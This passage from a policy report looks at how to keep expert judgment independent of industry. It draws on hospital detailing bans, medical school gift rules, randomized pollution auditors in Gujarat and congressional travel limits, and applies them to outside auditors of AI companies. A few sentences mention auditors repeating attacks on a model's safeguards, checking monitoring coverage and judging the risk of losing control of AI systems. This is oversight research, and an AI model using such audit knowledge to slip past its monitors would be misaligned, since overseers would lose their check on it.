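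Companies, not just experts, should file entries in the register, as drug companies do for Open Payments, because an expert may not think a dinner is worth mentioning. Somebody also has to check the entries. University of St Andrews' *Conflicts of Interest* (2025) notes that institutions have taken limited action over breaches of disclosure policies. The register should publish an entry soon after the expert accepts an invitation, so that she knows others will see it when she decides whether to accept. Experts who have accepted nothing should be able to record that. Otherwise, readers can't distinguish an expert who refused every invitation from one who never filled in the form.

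## Which rules and institutions have kept judgment independent?

*Structural safeguards* are rules or institutions that remove, limit or counterbalance experts' contact with industry, rather than only disclosing it. For example, Regulation FD stopped companies from tipping off favoured stock analysts. The best evidence on other safeguards comes from American hospitals that restricted drug representatives and from an experiment with pollution auditors in India.

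### Hospitals that restricted sales representatives

Between 2006 and 2012, some American academic medical centres (hospitals tied to medical schools) began to restrict visits from drug sales representatives. *Association Between Academic Medical Center Pharmaceutical Detailing Policies and Physician Prescribing* (Larkin, Ang and colleagues, 2017) compared 2,126 doctors at 19 of these centres with 24,593 similar doctors. It used 16 million prescriptions for 262 drugs, only some of which representatives promoted in person.

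Before the restrictions, the average promoted drug had 19.3% of the prescriptions in its class. Afterwards, its share fell by 1.67 percentage points relative to its share among the comparison doctors, a drop of 8.7% from its earlier level. Drugs that representatives didn't promote gained share.

This is a bigger change than the 2% rise in patients that Carey, Lieber and Miller found after a doctor's first payment, which makes sense because a hospital policy covers years of visits from every company. But a hospital that restricts representatives may also start encouraging cheaper drugs in other ways. Larkin told Managed Healthcare Executive, in *How pharma reps impact physician prescribing*, that the study "cannot definitively prove a causal link", though he thought the evidence was as good as possible without random assignment.

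Some policies worked better than others. Prescribing changed significantly at nine of the 19 centres. According to I.M. Matters (2017), eight of those nine were among the 11 centres that limited gifts, limited representatives' access to the building and had some means of enforcing the rules. Only one of the eight centres that lacked at least one of these measures saw a significant change. The sample is small, and a real fall at a centre with few doctors could have gone undetected. Still, the gap is large, and enforcement is a plausible explanation. Fewer than half of the clinical researchers interviewed at Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco, could describe their own institution's policy, according to *Doctors' Conflict-of-Interest*.

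No centre in the study banned sales visits completely. Larkin told Carnegie Mellon University that the most common restriction was a ban on meals and other small gifts. So it may be possible to remove much of the influence while keeping the information. That would be very useful for AI, where the information is worth more. The study doesn't quite establish this, because representatives who couldn't bring lunch may have got less of the doctors' time.

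France took the opposite approach with its 2004 charter on sales visits, which regulated what representatives told doctors. *Association between physicians' interaction with pharmaceutical companies and their clinical practices* cites a report by the French health authority that found the charter ineffective and hard to supervise. Regulators can check whether a company served lunch much more easily than whether its talk was balanced.

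Restrictions seem to have affected painkiller prescribing too. Eisenberg and colleagues (2020) found that opioid prescribing fell at academic hospitals that barred sales representatives, which is consistent with the review by Gharbia and colleagues.

### Gift bans for medical students

A rule may also affect people years after they leave the institution that imposed it. In *Medical school gift restriction policies and physician prescribing*, King, Essick and colleagues studied graduates of 14 medical schools that had restricted gifts from drug companies by 2004. They compared doctors who graduated under the restrictions with those who graduated two years before the rules began. To allow for changes over time, they also followed graduates of 20 schools that did not restrict gifts until 2008.

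The researchers then checked how often these doctors prescribed three newly marketed psychiatric drugs in 2008 and 2009. For the stimulant lisdexamfetamine, the shares of prescriptions were as follows.

| | Earlier graduates | Later graduates | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schools that restricted gifts by 2004 | 7.4% | 5.9% | −1.5 points |
| Schools that did so in 2008 | 8.3% | 9.1% | +0.8 points |

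The two changes differ by 2.3 points, and the raw figures give an odds ratio of about 0.71. King and colleagues report a much stronger effect, 0.44, after adjusting for things like the doctors' specialities and how patients paid, so the size of the effect depends heavily on the adjustments.

For the antipsychotic paliperidone, the odds ratio was 0.25, and it is almost the same in the raw figures. But only 102 doctors in the study prescribed the drug, and the confidence interval runs from 0.07 to 0.85. There was no significant effect for the third drug, the antidepressant desvenlafaxine, and its odds ratio of 1.54 was in the opposite direction. Desvenlafaxine had the strongest link to meals in the study by DeJong and colleagues, so an effect should have been easy to find.

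The estimated effects on the first two drugs were larger among graduates who had spent longer under the rules, although the confidence intervals overlap too much to be sure of the difference. Many of the 14 schools restricted gifts because of state laws or military rules. This strengthens the case that the restrictions caused the effects, because a school that had to restrict gifts is less likely to have been changing its teaching for the same reasons.

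Limits on contact have a drawback. *Barriers and facilitators to the uptake of new medicines into clinical practice*, a systematic review, found that doctors took up new medicines more slowly, and used them less, where institutions or laws restricted drug marketing. None of the three drugs in King's study was a breakthrough, so patients probably lost little from the limits. Patients who need an underused drug could lose more, as the research on statins suggests.

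Among AI experts, a ban on company-paid meals, travel and fees would suit academics best, because they could still read a company's papers and test its models. They would lose some conversation with companies, and researchers at poorer universities would lose conference travel. If King and colleagues are right about training, the ban should cover doctoral students and policy fellows as well as professors. It would do little to protect the independence of evaluators, whose main tie to a company is access.

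### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required many of its most polluting factories to submit a yearly audit. Each factory used to choose and pay its own auditor. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested what would happen if factories could do neither.

Regulators, auditors and factories all told the researchers beforehand that the audits were unreliable. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant would have cost around 40,000. Some auditors were evidently selling reports without taking all the measurements.

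The researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator and covered all 473 eligible factories in two industrial regions. They chose about half at random and changed four things for them:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings.
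- In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end, the engineers also repeated readings at some of the other factories, without warning the auditors there. The table compares the auditors' readings with the engineers' for all pollutants combined. The figures for the new system are approximate because they are sums of the study's regression estimates.

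| | Within the legal limit, according to auditors | Within the limit, according to engineers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory hires the auditor | 84.5% | 55.7% | 28.8 points |
| New system | 66.9% | 61.5% | 5.4 points |

So the new system removed about 80% of the false reports of compliance. Under the old one, auditors had tended to report factories as just inside the limit, where they would attract little attention. Auditors reported that 7% of factories were over the limit for soot and other airborne particles, while the engineers found that 59% were.

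Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm reported more violations at the factories that hadn't hired it. So the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest auditors.

About six months after the last audit, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories in the new system, a reduction that J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* puts at 28%. Capping the most extreme readings shrinks the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, though the researchers had reasons to think those readings were genuine. Nearly all the reduction came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed.

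The regulator's penalties probably explain this pattern. The regulator threatened to close factories or cut off their power less than 10% of the time when they exceeded the limit by less than half, and more than 70% of the time when they were at more than ten times the limit. Honest reports led factories to clean up where the reports were likely to bring such a threat.

Duflo and colleagues can't tell which of the four changes had the largest effect, because they introduced the first three together. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, but something else could have changed at the same time. They argue that the changes depend on each other. An auditor whom a factory can replace gains from a reputation for leniency, even if someone occasionally checks the readings. An auditor who gets a fixed fee but faces no checks could take the money and skip the work.

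The new system cost about $1,300 per factory. The researchers tentatively value the benefits at $7,300, under assumptions they call strong. They warn that the effects might weaken after two years, for example if the engineers began colluding with the auditors. The regulator was convinced enough to approve the changes in 2012 but did not put them into practice until January 2015, according to 3ie (2019). Software now assigns auditors at random across the state, and factories pay a fixed fee.

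### The AI companies' auditors

In December 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists their other commitments. By the same date, each company is to form an internal safety team and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. By then, each company also aims to have convened an independent board committee to review compliance. The pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish.

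Each company will hire its own auditor, as factories in Gujarat used to. These auditors may still report honestly. Duflo and colleagues note that auditors have more to lose from a bad reputation when there are only a few of them, as there are in AI. But they add that even very concentrated audit markets in the United States have not reliably produced honest reports without regulatory oversight.

Random assignment would be harder in AI. More auditors volunteered for the Gujarat experiment than it could use, but few organisations can evaluate the most advanced models. If five were qualified to audit a company and two had commercial ties to it, the draw would be among three. An AI audit also takes much longer to set up than a one-day factory visit. For complicated audits, Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year at a time, so that they don't have to keep starting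 again.

A central pool is more practical, and Anthropic itself has suggested one. The six companies could pay into it under a fixed formula, and a third party could assign the auditors and set their fees.

It is hard to decide who that should be. The US government already has a centre in the Commerce Department that tests AI models, but PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. A pool under that centre might make auditors depend less on companies but more on politicians. Another model comes from accounting, where a private nonprofit corporation has decided since 2002 who may audit public companies in the United States. It can also investigate and fine auditors, but each company still chooses and pays its own.

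Rechecking would work for only part of an AI audit. Engineers in Gujarat could return to the same chimney and measure the same gas. Similarly, a second audit team could repeat an attack on a model's safeguards or check whether the company's monitoring covers every copy of the model. But it couldn't measure the chance of losing control of a future system. To check that judgment, it could only examine the same evidence separately and see whether it reached the same conclusion.

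The kind of bias also differs. The Gujarat auditors must often have known that their readings were false, whereas an AI evaluator who likes the company's staff may sincerely believe her conclusions. Paying her from a pool would remove her fear of losing the contract, but it wouldn't change whom she likes.

Finally, a truthful audit needs to have consequences. The factories that cleaned up were mainly those facing closure. An AI company that ignores its auditor's findings under a voluntary agreement risks embarrassment, and perhaps a stricter law later.

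Of the safeguards for outside evaluators, this one has the best evidence. It would cost money and reduce continuity somewhat, and auditors might sometimes get assignments that didn't match their skills. Companies would also have to give access to people they hadn't chosen.

### Privately paid travel in Congress

The House of Representatives tightened its travel rules in 2007 after a lobbying scandal. A company or group that employs lobbyists can now generally pay only for trips to one-day events. A sponsor without lobbyists can pay for up to four days in the United States or seven abroad. The House Committee on Ethics has to approve both kinds of trip in advance.

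The rules still allow a nonprofit with close ties to lobbyists to sponsor a trip. The Information Technology Industry Council lobbies, so it would normally have been limited to a much shorter event than the three-day visit to Austin, but its institute could pay for the whole trip. The rules also cover only donors who gave money for a particular trip, not companies that support the sponsor's general budget.

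Politico and the Howard Center for Investigative Journalism counted at least 17,000 privately paid trips by members of Congress and their staff since 2012, or more than a thousand a year. The rules left plenty of room for travel, though without them there might have been more trips, or more lavish ones.

Congress could close the gap by treating a nonprofit as a lobbying organisation if organisations that employ lobbyists control it or provide much of its money. This test would be easy to apply to the ITI Institute but harder to apply to a university or a large think tank that takes some company donations. Aides might lose useful courses as well as the tours.

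A legislature could also pay for the trips itself. The Austin trip cost less than $18,000, a small amount for a legislature that is deciding how to regulate AI. With public money, a committee's own staff could set the agenda and include people the companies wouldn't invite. This would suit legislative aides, who need to see the technology but don't need hospitality from a company or a group close to one. Companies would still decide what to show visitors.

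### Moving supervisors around

Bank regulators have tried to keep their staff from becoming friends with the bankers they supervise. In the United States, they usually move the official in charge of supervising a large bank to another job after about five years. They have also moved some examiners out of the banks' buildings and back to the agencies' own offices.

Both steps follow from Kwak's account of relationships and Beim's account of the New York Fed, but neither has evidence comparable to the hospital studies. Rotation alone may not be enough. In Gujarat, even before the experiment, an audit firm could work for the same factory for only three years in a row, and auditors needed a new certificate every two years, but false reports were still common because the factory chose the next auditor.

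Rotation should work better for bank examiners, because the bank doesn't choose them. But a new examiner needs months to understand a complicated bank and depends heavily on its staff while she learns, which may make her more deferential at first. Examiners who work off site also know less about the bank, because they aren't there to hear what is going on.

For AI, rotation would best suit evaluators who work inside a company for long periods. METR could keep its team at Anthropic but replace two of the six members each year, so that someone always knew the systems. Anthropic might object if those people then moved to OpenAI, because they would know Anthropic's secrets. A gap between assignments would reduce that risk, but it would leave scarce experts idle or on other work. A simpler step would be to have colleagues who have never worked at the company review the team's conclusions. Stronger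 professional identity might also help, though the survey of Dutch supervisors is weak evidence for this.

### The tobacco treaty

The strictest rule on officials' contact with an industry is Article 5.3 of the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty, which requires governments to protect their tobacco policies from the industry's commercial and other vested interests. The guidelines that countries adopted in 2008 recommend that officials meet tobacco companies only when strictly necessary for regulation, and that they do so openly. The guidelines also advise against partnerships and voluntary agreements with the industry.

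The article's effect is hard to measure. Countries vary widely in how strictly they apply it, and the strictest may already have been tougher on tobacco. A fall in smoking could also come from taxes or advertising bans that would have passed without the article. There is no comparison group like the one in Larkin's study.

The guidelines rest on the view that the tobacco industry's interests and public health are in irreconcilable conflict. Few people would say the same about AI, which may help to cure diseases. Officials who regulate tobacco can also find out how many people smoke and how many die from it without asking a cigarette company. Officials who refused to meet AI developers would know much less about unreleased models and would probably write worse rules.

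The recommendation about openness is easier to apply to AI. An official could meet AI companies whenever her work required it, with a colleague present, and publish the date, subject and attendees. She could turn down purely social invitations. A company may describe problems less frankly if it expects a public record. A confidential annex for security matters could preserve some candour, provided someone outside the agency could inspect it.

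### Paying for other voices

A government can pay for contact with independent advisers instead of reducing contact with companies. Medicine has done this since the 1980s through *academic detailing*, in which trained educators visit doctors to discuss the best evidence on treatments. *Academic Detailing Interventions and Evidence-Based Prescribing* explains that the inventors of academic detailing copied the method from drug representatives, whose personal visits worked well. The educators use noncommercial sources and adapt each conversation to what the doctor already knows and believes.

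The review calls academic detailing effective at encouraging evidence-based prescribing, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to inform busy people without a sponsor. But this doesn't show that an educator's visit can cancel the effect of a sales visit. A doctor who hears from both may remember the representative she sees every month better than the educator who came once.

A legislature could offer the same service to aides who work on AI. Before a company tour, an independent researcher might spend an hour explaining what the aides were likely to see, what a demonstration could leave out and which questions to ask, then return after the tour to discuss the answers. Hendrycks's dinner talk on the San Francisco trip was a small version of this, but the trip's organisers had chosen him.

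The main drawback of this safeguard is its cost. Someone also has to decide who counts as independent, and a government might pick critics it finds convenient. A person who has never seen an unreleased model can't easily rebut a company employee who has, so the safeguard suits aides and officials, who mostly need a second opinion on matters already public, more than evaluators who work with secret evidence.

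### Rules for scientific panels on AI

Governments have also set up expert panels on AI, and their rules on industry ties differ. Article 68 of the European Union's AI Act requires members of the EU's scientific panel to be independent of any company that provides AI systems or general-purpose models, and to publicly declare their interests. The panel can warn the AI Office about dangerous models, so a biased member could affect enforcement.

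The United Nations' scientific panel on AI has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity. The General Assembly's 2025 resolution requires candidates to disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest, and allows no more than two members with the same nationality or affiliation. The limit on affiliation prevents any one company from filling the panel with its staff, though it wouldn't stop several companies with a common interest from each having someone on it.

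The *International AI Safety Report* is written by independent experts who have full discretion over the text. AI developers have been among the outside organisations that commented on drafts, so companies can point out mistakes but can't decide what the report says. However, companies with staff to spare can send more comments than a small charity can, and readers can't easily see which sentences changed as a result.

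None of these arrangements has had a real test. The nearest evidence comes from studies of how members of the FDA's advisory committees vote, and those studies have conflicting results. The EU's rule is the strictest of the three, but its strength depends on what counts as independence. Someone with no current job at a company could still have a strong reason to stay on good terms with it if they left it last year, hold a research grant from it or hope to work there next.

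A strict rule also shrinks an already small pool of experts, since many of the people who best understand frontier models work for the developers or recently did. A panel could still draw on their knowledge by inviting them to give evidence and answer questions, then asking them to leave before members agreed on their conclusions. This arrangement would suit academics who serve on panels part-time, because they would give up company money during their term but could continue their research. The panel would still see companies' unpublished results only if the companies chose to share them.
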